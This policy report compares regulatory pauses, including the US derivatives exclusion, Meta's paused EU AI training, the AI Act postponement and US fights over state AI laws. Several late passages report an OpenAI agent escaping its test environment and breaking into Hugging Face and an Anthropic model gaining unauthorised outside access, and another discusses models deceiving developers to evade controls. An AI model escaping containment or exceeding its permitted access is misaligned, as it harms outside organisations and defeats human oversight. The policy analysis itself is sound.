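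On 24 July the CFTC offered to hold off on new swap rules until Congress returned in 1999, except in an emergency. Congress imposed a ban anyway, to last until 31 March 1999. The ban added only a few months to the pause the agency had already offered, but it also showed that Born had little support in Congress.

Between the offer and the ban, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had borrowed heavily and used derivatives to make very large bets. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing that the fund's failure would damage other firms, organised a meeting that led to a private rescue. The CFTC said this proved its questions were urgent. But its staff had received the fund's annual accounts in March and seen nothing alarming in them. A reporting requirement would have helped only if the reports revealed the danger and someone recognised it.

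### How the exclusion became permanent

Unlike the tax ban, the derivatives moratorium ended. Three weeks later, the CFTC still had not proposed any new swap rules, and Born left the agency in June 1999. That November, with her successor's support, the working group issued its report, which recommended that Congress exclude swaps between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforced.

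Congress largely did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, passed as part of another large spending bill in December 2000. Jickling (2003) observed in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* that by 2000 the swaps market met only the first of the CFTC's four conditions, on who could take part. Many contracts were standardised, and firms had introduced or proposed exchanges and clearing houses for swaps. Born had asked whether the old conditions still fitted the market, and Congress removed most of them after finding that they did not.

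The derivatives market is a clear case of entrenchment. It had outgrown the terms of its exemption and become too large for Congress to leave its contracts in legal doubt. But Congress could have declared the contracts enforceable and still required dealers to report them and hold capital against losses.

The moratorium was probably not the main reason it chose otherwise. *From bombs to boons*, a study of the decade before the act, puts more weight on a change in how people understood derivatives and financial risk. Three other agencies opposed Born, so she might well have failed to produce a rule even if Congress had not intervened.

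### Derivatives and the 2008 crisis

The market grew about sevenfold in the next eight years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, reported that contracts worldwide had a notional value of $94 trillion in June 2000 (*The global OTC derivatives market continues to grow*, 2000) and $683.7 trillion in June 2008 (*OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008*, 2008).

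Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. They usually don't exchange it, so it greatly overstates what they could lose. The cost of replacing every contract is a better measure. It was $3.2 trillion at the end of 2000, according to BIS's *Slowdown of the global OTC derivatives market* (2001), and rose to $20.4 trillion in June 2008. The market was growing quickly before the act and outside the United States, so an American law cannot explain all of the increase.

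Credit default swaps were a small part of the derivatives market but caused much of the damage. In these contracts, the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower or a security defaults. The insurance group AIG sold this protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities and did not have to set aside reserves to pay claims. When American house prices fell, AIG could not meet its obligations, and the government ultimately committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it. State insurance regulators could not intervene because the 2000 act barred them from regulating these swaps, even though the swaps resembled insurance, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

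In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created to explain the crisis, called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It found that credit default swaps had encouraged risky mortgage lending and let investors place multiple bets on the same mortgages. It also found that the swaps had spread panic because nobody could see who owed what to whom. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to get information on the bank's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

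Only six of the ten commissioners signed the report. One of them was Born, who had taken part in the dispute she was helping to judge. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas dissented in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, arguing that derivatives unrelated to credit had played no meaningful part and that banks had failed in European countries with stricter rules. Peter Wallison, who blamed American housing policy, wrote a separate 108-page dissent, according to Courthouse News.

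The three dissenters were right that most derivatives did not cause the crisis. Interest-rate contracts made up about two-thirds of the market in 2000, so the market's total growth is a poor measure of the danger. But the dissenters agreed that ineffective regulation had contributed to AIG's failure, and the majority conceded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and had not used it. The 2000 act therefore probably made the crisis worse without being its main cause. According to Lincoln's *Forgotten Lessons of Deregulation*, several officials who had supported the policy, including Clinton and the former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, later acknowledged that they had been wrong.

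### Why the results were so different

The internet tax ban mainly cost states revenue, which they could estimate each year and make up with other taxes. The risks from derivatives built up out of sight in private contracts, then caused losses all at once, many of them to people who had never traded derivatives.

The two policies also left authorities with very different powers. States could not tax internet access, but they could still tax internet companies' income and property. The ban did not restrict other regulation of those companies, whereas a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would restrict regulation itself. The 2000 act removed much of regulators' power to monitor the swaps market and to require firms to prepare for losses. The CFTC could have learned a great deal just by requiring dealers to report their trades.

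Regular renewal also helped the internet tax ban. Congress had to reconsider the ban several times before making it permanent, and could adjust its terms as people moved from dial-up to faster connections. The derivatives act had no expiry date, so Congress did not have to review it as credit default swaps spread. Congress revisited the rules only after the financial crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required many swaps to go through clearing houses and added reporting requirements.

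The tax ban does some harm, however. Some states objected from the start to losing control over their own taxes, and the ban favours internet access over other services that states can still tax. The Budget Office warned that the losses could grow if more telecommunications services and online content came to count as internet access. But Congress could repeal the ban if it decided that it had become too expensive, and states could start collecting the tax without anyone needing a bailout first.

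## Europe: Meta's halted AI training and the postponed duties of the AI Act

In June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put off a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts because regulators had doubts about it. Meta waited eleven months while the regulators worked out how privacy law applied. In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the duties in its AI Act because the technical standards that explain them were not ready. In the meantime, companies can keep selling the products those duties cover.

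### Meta's plan

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model, a type of AI that produces text, on content that adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC supervises Meta for the whole EU.

Meta relied on legitimate interests, the GDPR ground that many online advertising companies had also used, and did not intend to ask for consent. It gave users until 26 June to object. They had to justify their objections, according to *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence*, a notice from Poland's data protection authority (UODO).

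GRIP's *Meta pauses AI development plans in Europe after privacy complaints* reported that the campaign group noyb had complained to regulators in 11 European countries. The DPC met Meta on 13 June, and Meta postponed the training until further notice, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). In Britain, the ICO welcomed Meta's decision to agree to a similar request in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

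Accounts differ on why Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) stepped in, though they could both be true. According to heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being*, the DPC had at first wanted to approve the plan and changed its mind after protests. In its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the DPC said that it had found problems in Meta's early correspondence, and did not mention the protests.

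Meta said it was disappointed and called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation", Silicon Republic reported. It had some reason to feel badly treated, because it had told its regulator about the plan three months in advance. A company that consults its regulator can lose time to one that does not. OpenAI, by contrast, had already retired ChatGPT's early models when Canada's privacy commissioners ruled on them.

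The timing mattered to users, however, because a developer cannot easily remove someone's posts from a model that has already been trained on them. An objection is therefore much more useful before training than afterwards.

### The European opinion

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, for a formal opinion. It wanted a common answer for Europe. Otherwise, national regulators might have reached different conclusions about the same training data, as the four Canadian offices later did about ChatGPT.

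The EDPB (2024) listed the DPC's four questions:

1. When and how can an AI model count as anonymous?
2. How can a company show that legitimate interests justify its use of personal data to develop a model?
3. How can it show this when it deploys the model?
4. What are the consequences if a developer used personal data unlawfully to build the model?

Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If nobody could recover personal data from a finished model, the model would fall outside the law, even though the law covered the data used to train it.

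The EDPB adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024, about three months after the request. It confirmed that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for developing and deploying AI models. This was probably the most valuable part for Meta, since a consent requirement would have excluded the data of everyone who didn't respond when asked.

The EDPB was less definite about anonymity, which it said regulators should assess case by case, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024). The lawyers Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies had hoped for practical solutions and were only "partway there".

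The EDPB also left out several subjects, including sensitive data, profiling, automated decisions and impact assessments, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Sensitive data is the most serious omission, since people often mention their illnesses, religion and politics in public posts. The EDPB therefore answered the general question of whether a company can train a model without consent, but not whether Meta could use all the data it planned to.

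### What users gained

After the opinion, Meta revised its plan and set 27 May 2025 as the new start date. The DPC gathered comments from other European regulators and made recommendations. According to the Data Protection Commission, Meta's improvements included:

- clearer notices, with notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025
- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and everywhere in Europe
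- a longer notice period, and information on how to make all past posts private
- steps to remove identifying details, and filters on both the training data and the model's output
- updated assessments of the risks and of Meta's legal basis.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025.

These gains mostly helped people who noticed the notification and acted on it. Meta still did not have to ask for permission. A person without an account could appear in a friend's public post and never receive a notice. The DPC did not say how many people had objected, a figure that would have helped show whether the new form worked.

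Still, this pause went better than most. Meta stopped the training, and the regulator asked for guidance within three months and received it three months later. The pause had no end date, but this put pressure on Meta, which, like American drone companies, wanted a quick answer because it was not going ahead without one.

The DPC could have recommended most of the same changes without a pause, but Meta would have had less reason to accept them after training the model. The DPC attributes the improvements to its own dealings with Meta, so the pause may have contributed more to them than the opinion did.

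### Why the AI Act depends on standards

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed duties concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. The second is AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices.

Companies that supply these systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Legislators wrote the requirements in broad terms and relied on European standardisation organisations to supply the technical detail. If a company follows an official "harmonised" standard, authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the requirements.

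The Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to look for bias in its data. Without a standard, the company must decide for itself which groups to compare and how large a gap between them is acceptable. Upstart and its outside monitor could not agree on similar questions about lending.

In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission warned that harmonised standards and other guidance for high-risk systems were still missing. Governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies and the bodies that would assess their products. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market supervision, although they were due to do so in August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

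Companies had a stronger argument about fair notice than California's business groups did, because the European standards were supposed to contain much of the practical detail. But some duties depend on standards much less than others. Without a standard, a company can still start documenting how its system works and make sure that a person can overrule it.

### From a flexible start to fixed dates

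In autumn 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify the EU's digital laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that several business representatives wanted the rules on high-risk systems to apply later, while campaign groups and members of the public opposed a delay. Small companies asked for guidance and practical tools rather than changes to the law.

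The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Under the draft text, available from the Council of the European Union, the duties would have begun only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. Companies would then have had 6 or 12 months to prepare, depending on the type of system. If the support never arrived, the duties would have begun anyway on a final date.

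| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date in the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after support is ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 6 extra months | 2 December 2026 |

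A flexible start fits the reason for the delay, because companies get extra time only while they lack guidance. But it makes planning difficult and, like the delay that CalChamber sought in California, could reward companies for prolonging the drafting. The final dates would have limited that reward.

Industry groups disagreed about how to set the dates. According to Niestadt, the telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted to link the dates to standards and guidance. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates and proposed the two that became law.

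In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates to make the law more predictable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026).

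The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed high-risk uses would have begun. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that, to finish in time, legislators had separated the AI changes from a wider package that would also amend the GDPR.

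Companies now have certainty, but also the longest delay the Commission proposed. The duties will not apply until December 2027, even if the standards are ready early that year. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or ask for another postponement. Legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the necessary support ready "in due time", but did not explain why the standards had been late, which makes it hard to judge whether the new dates are realistic.

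The EU's legislators could change the AI Act's dates themselves, unlike the California appeal court that refused businesses a matching delay. They did this publicly and gave every company covered by a duty the same start date, which is fairer than a private assurance to one firm. But they added no new reporting duty for the extra time, so the delay itself will produce little evidence about how high-risk systems behave.

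### Products that may never have to comply

The new dates also affect which products the high-risk rules will ever cover. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

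For the listed high-risk uses, the postponement gives companies 16 more months to launch products that don't have to comply as long as they stay unchanged. Software for ranking job applicants that enters the market in November 2027 could stay there indefinitely on those terms, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

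This is more direct entrenchment than in most of the earlier cases, because the law itself protects products for arriving early. Its effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers update many AI systems often, so some will lose the protection. But the rule could also discourage a company from making a major improvement, such as replacing a biased model, if that would bring the whole system under the Act.

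Other laws, including the GDPR, still apply to these products. The original Act already contained the exemption, and legislators widened it by moving the date.

### Objections to the postponement

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the changes "technical in nature" and said it had no alternative policies to compare. The second claim is hard to accept, since Parliament replaced the flexible start with fixed dates a few months later. The Commission could at least have compared those two options, or postponed only the duties that depended most on standards.

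It did estimate that later dates for high-risk systems would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt. The estimate covers companies' costs but not the number of people who might lose a job or a benefit because of a faulty system during the delay.

Before the proposal appeared, civil-society groups and trade unions called on the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and several other changes, and said the proposals went far beyond "targeted modification".

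The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply. But they opposed the Commission's plans to end the registration of systems that companies had decided were not high-risk despite being intended for a listed use, and to drop companies' duty to train their staff in using AI. They also asked for strict limits on the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

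Critics won more on these points than on the delay. Under the final law, companies must still register such systems, but with less information. They must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. They can use sensitive data to look for bias only where "strictly necessary". Legislators also cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four, and banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

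### A year without penalties for general-purpose models

The postponement did not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include frontier models. Their developers must document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce serious risks.

These duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of older models have until 2027 to comply. Like California's regulations on automated decisions, the law included a fixed grace period from the beginning, but in Europe the duties already applied during that period.

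Developers also had a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after hearing from 1,000 stakeholders, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show how they comply. But it gives them less protection than a harmonised standard would, because it creates no presumption of conformity.

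Companies that signed the code were also supposed to get time to put it into practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta, which had set a restart date for its training two months earlier, refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and argued that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

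Kaplan's objection has some basis, since a code written by experts could require more than legislators intended. But the grace period on penalties applied to every developer, so Meta gave up little by not signing. A longer grace period for companies that signed, or a shorter one for those that did not, would have given developers a stronger reason to sign.

The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these models, used the year to collect information and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of them, described the office's approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This was more active supervision than companies usually receive during a pause, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much these private conversations changed what developers did.

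### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also require corrective measures from developers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A Commission official promised developers a "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

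That approach was already in doubt after a serious incident in July, when an AI agent from OpenAI escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence".

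The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about how they manage serious risks. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

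On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control. He warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If so, the previous year's cooperation had not given officials everything they needed, and they could demand the rest only because the grace period had ended on time.

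The investigation also raises the question of whether the AI Act covers the incidents, which the Commission might have answered earlier. The Act exempts some research and testing, and lawyers told Constantin that it therefore doesn't apply, since the agents escaped during tests. The argument looks weaker once an agent has broken into another company's computers, but legislators may not have had such a case in mind. In November 2025 the Commission acknowledged that companies needed guidance on the research exemptions and promised to prioritize it. Eleven months later the AI Office was demanding information from both companies while lawyers still disputed whether the Act applied.

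## The United States: AI companies' requests for relief from state laws and investigations

Unlike the European Union, which could postpone parts of its AI Act, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI. Companies instead asked the federal government for pre-emption, meaning that federal law would displace the laws that states were beginning to write.

AI companies ask for very different kinds of relief from state laws. Some want Congress to block the laws and put nothing in their place, while others want one federal rule to replace them. A company may also ask for relief that starts immediately and lasts until a federal rule exists, much like the pauses firms sought in earlier cases. If Congress never writes that rule, the company would have no rules to follow.

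### OpenAI's two requests

In March 2025 the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, participating companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models, classified intelligence about threats, and an easier route to government contracts.

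The proposal was a request for immediate relief. The government would coordinate technical standards, but the proposal set no date for them and did not make relief depend on companies meeting them. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could displace state laws, so the White House could not grant the most valuable part of the deal.

The count of 781 bills greatly overstated the burden, since most state bills never pass and many of these did not concern frontier models. Lehane's example of a harmful state rule was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane also argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which would help China catch up. That may be true, but the same objection applies to a federal safety law, so it is an argument for having no rules.

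Five months later OpenAI made a request directly to California. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant once it signed a similar framework, such as the European code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and was working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models.

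Lehane was right that federal testers have access to secret information and national security expertise that a state lacks. But a developer would have qualified by signing a framework, even if it then failed to follow it. Because of Europe's grace period on penalties, California would have relied for the first year on a promise that nobody could enforce.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the letter an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was seeking a more lenient regulator. This is only partly fair, because the European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any American state law. California would mainly have lost the power to act when a company broke its commitments.

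### What other companies wanted

Google also responded to the White House in March 2025, asking for a national framework for frontier models in place of separate state laws. In September 2025, Meta announced a political committee with tens of millions of dollars to spend on supporting state candidates who favoured AI development.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They relied on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or excessively burden trade between states. They added that states do not gain authority to pass sweeping AI laws when Congress does nothing.

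States do not need Congress's permission to legislate, however, so they can act even when Congress has not. The courts have also become reluctant to use the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine against laws that treat local and outside firms alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig farming even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. A challenge to a state AI law could still succeed, but a federal statute preempting such laws would give Andreessen Horowitz a much surer remedy.

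Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard. The company later endorsed California's frontier law, SB 53. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Anthropic also offered a model law for use at the federal, state or international level that would impose duties only on the largest developers. The proposal was among the lightest of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, and the only one without measures to secure the models themselves.

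### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. It imposed no federal safety duties in return. Supporters cited the 1998 ban on internet taxes as a model, although Congress initially limited that ban to three years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

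Within weeks of the moratorium's defeat, California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed stronger transparency duties for frontier AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's legislature had already passed its RAISE Act, and a Republican in Michigan had introduced a bill on frontier AI. If the moratorium had survived, states probably could not have enforced such laws until 2035.

House leaders tried again late in 2025. StateScoop, a news site that covers state government technology, reported that they were seeking support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed.

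### An order against state laws

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also threatened to withhold broadband funding and other grants from states with such laws. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

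The order did not suspend any state law. To stop one, the task force would have to convince a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and many of the sponsors were Republicans.

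States had become more cautious, but the order was probably not the main reason. Governors had vetoed or derailed some of the broadest bills before Trump signed it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. In August 2025, four months before the order, its legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments. The White House later named the law as a target (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

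### A review of old investigations

The administration also reconsidered federal enforcement. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to review investigations begun under President Biden and make sure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also called for the FTC to review its completed orders and change or cancel those that were too burdensome.

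One of those orders concerned Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC alleged that one of the assistant's features could produce detailed fake customer reviews from very little information, and Rytr agreed to stop offering any service dedicated to writing reviews. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the order and set it aside, citing the plan.

The FTC had a respectable legal reason for the reversal. Its two Republican commissioners had dissented in 2024, arguing that a tool was not unlawful just because customers could misuse it. A separate federal rule still bans fake reviews, so the people who post them remain liable. But the reversal freed Rytr permanently and required nothing from it, much as the securities regulator did for crypto companies when it dropped its cases against them. The FTC also left open how much a developer must do to prevent foreseeable misuse, which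 is the question other AI companies most need answered.

### Three state laws with one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

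The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), CSIS, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
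| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

Companies influenced these laws considerably without help from Washington. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that none of the newer laws includes. Legislators removed audit requirements from drafts of both the California and New York laws, in New York after fierce opposition. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law mostly made that practice mandatory and let the state penalise a company that broke its own promises.

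The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits will address this weakness, but not until 2028.

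SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. A developer must report losing control of a model only if someone died or was injured. It must report a model that deceives it to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It was therefore unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

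### How states agreed to defer

California did not accept OpenAI's proposal, but its law includes a narrower form of deference to federal standards. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

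This arrangement avoids duplicate reports and still lets California enforce the duty. Signing a European code or a private agreement with CAISI would not qualify. The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still publish its framework and protect whistleblowers.

New York and Illinois have similar clauses, and Illinois also says the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could use these clauses to create a single set of duties without repealing any state law. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether the clauses would protect the states from a federal challenge.

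### The three-year bargain in the House

On 4 June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that paired federal duties with a temporary bar on some state laws. It was the closest Congress had come to offering relief from state laws in exchange for federal regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent audits as the bill's main provisions on frontier AI.

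The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* was stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It counted any loss of control over a frontier model as a serious incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. A large developer that broke its main audit duties could have owed $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could have opted in to help enforce those duties.

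In exchange, the draft would have barred states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and their general laws would have remained in force. Suits like those state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in 2026 could therefore have continued, to the extent that they relied on ordinary consumer protection law.

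The bar on state regulation of AI development applied to every model, but the federal safety duties that came with it covered only frontier models from companies with more than $50 million in revenue. For all other models, states would have lost the power to regulate development, and no federal safety rule would have replaced state rules.

The line between development and deployment was also unclear. SB 53 requires a safety report when a company releases a model, which looks like a rule on deployment, but the report describes assessments the company made during development. Courts could have spent much of the three years deciding which state duties still applied.

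Both the bar and the audit requirement would have expired three years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed them. This was fairer than a ban on state laws with no end date, since Congress would have had to look at the results. But CAISI would first have had to license auditors and write regulations, so the audits might have run for much less than three years. Auditors would also have had to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and there is no settled method for doing that. An auditor who missed a danger could have been sued only for willful misconduct.

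The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office invited comments on the draft in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the first unfavourable one came the same day. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

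Seven weeks later, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller, bipartisan bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it drew on the June draft and proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by mid-September. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one as enacted, a 2025 law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent.

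### From relief to calls for regulation

The government gained access to AI companies' models, which was part of the partnership OpenAI had proposed, without Congress granting the companies relief from state laws. By mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring a government review of the most capable models, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

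OpenAI's position also changed. In August 2026, after its agent's break-in, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), though a year and a half earlier it had wanted protection from state AI laws. *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation* (Willing, 2026) described the company as supporting amendments to SB 53 and "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework.

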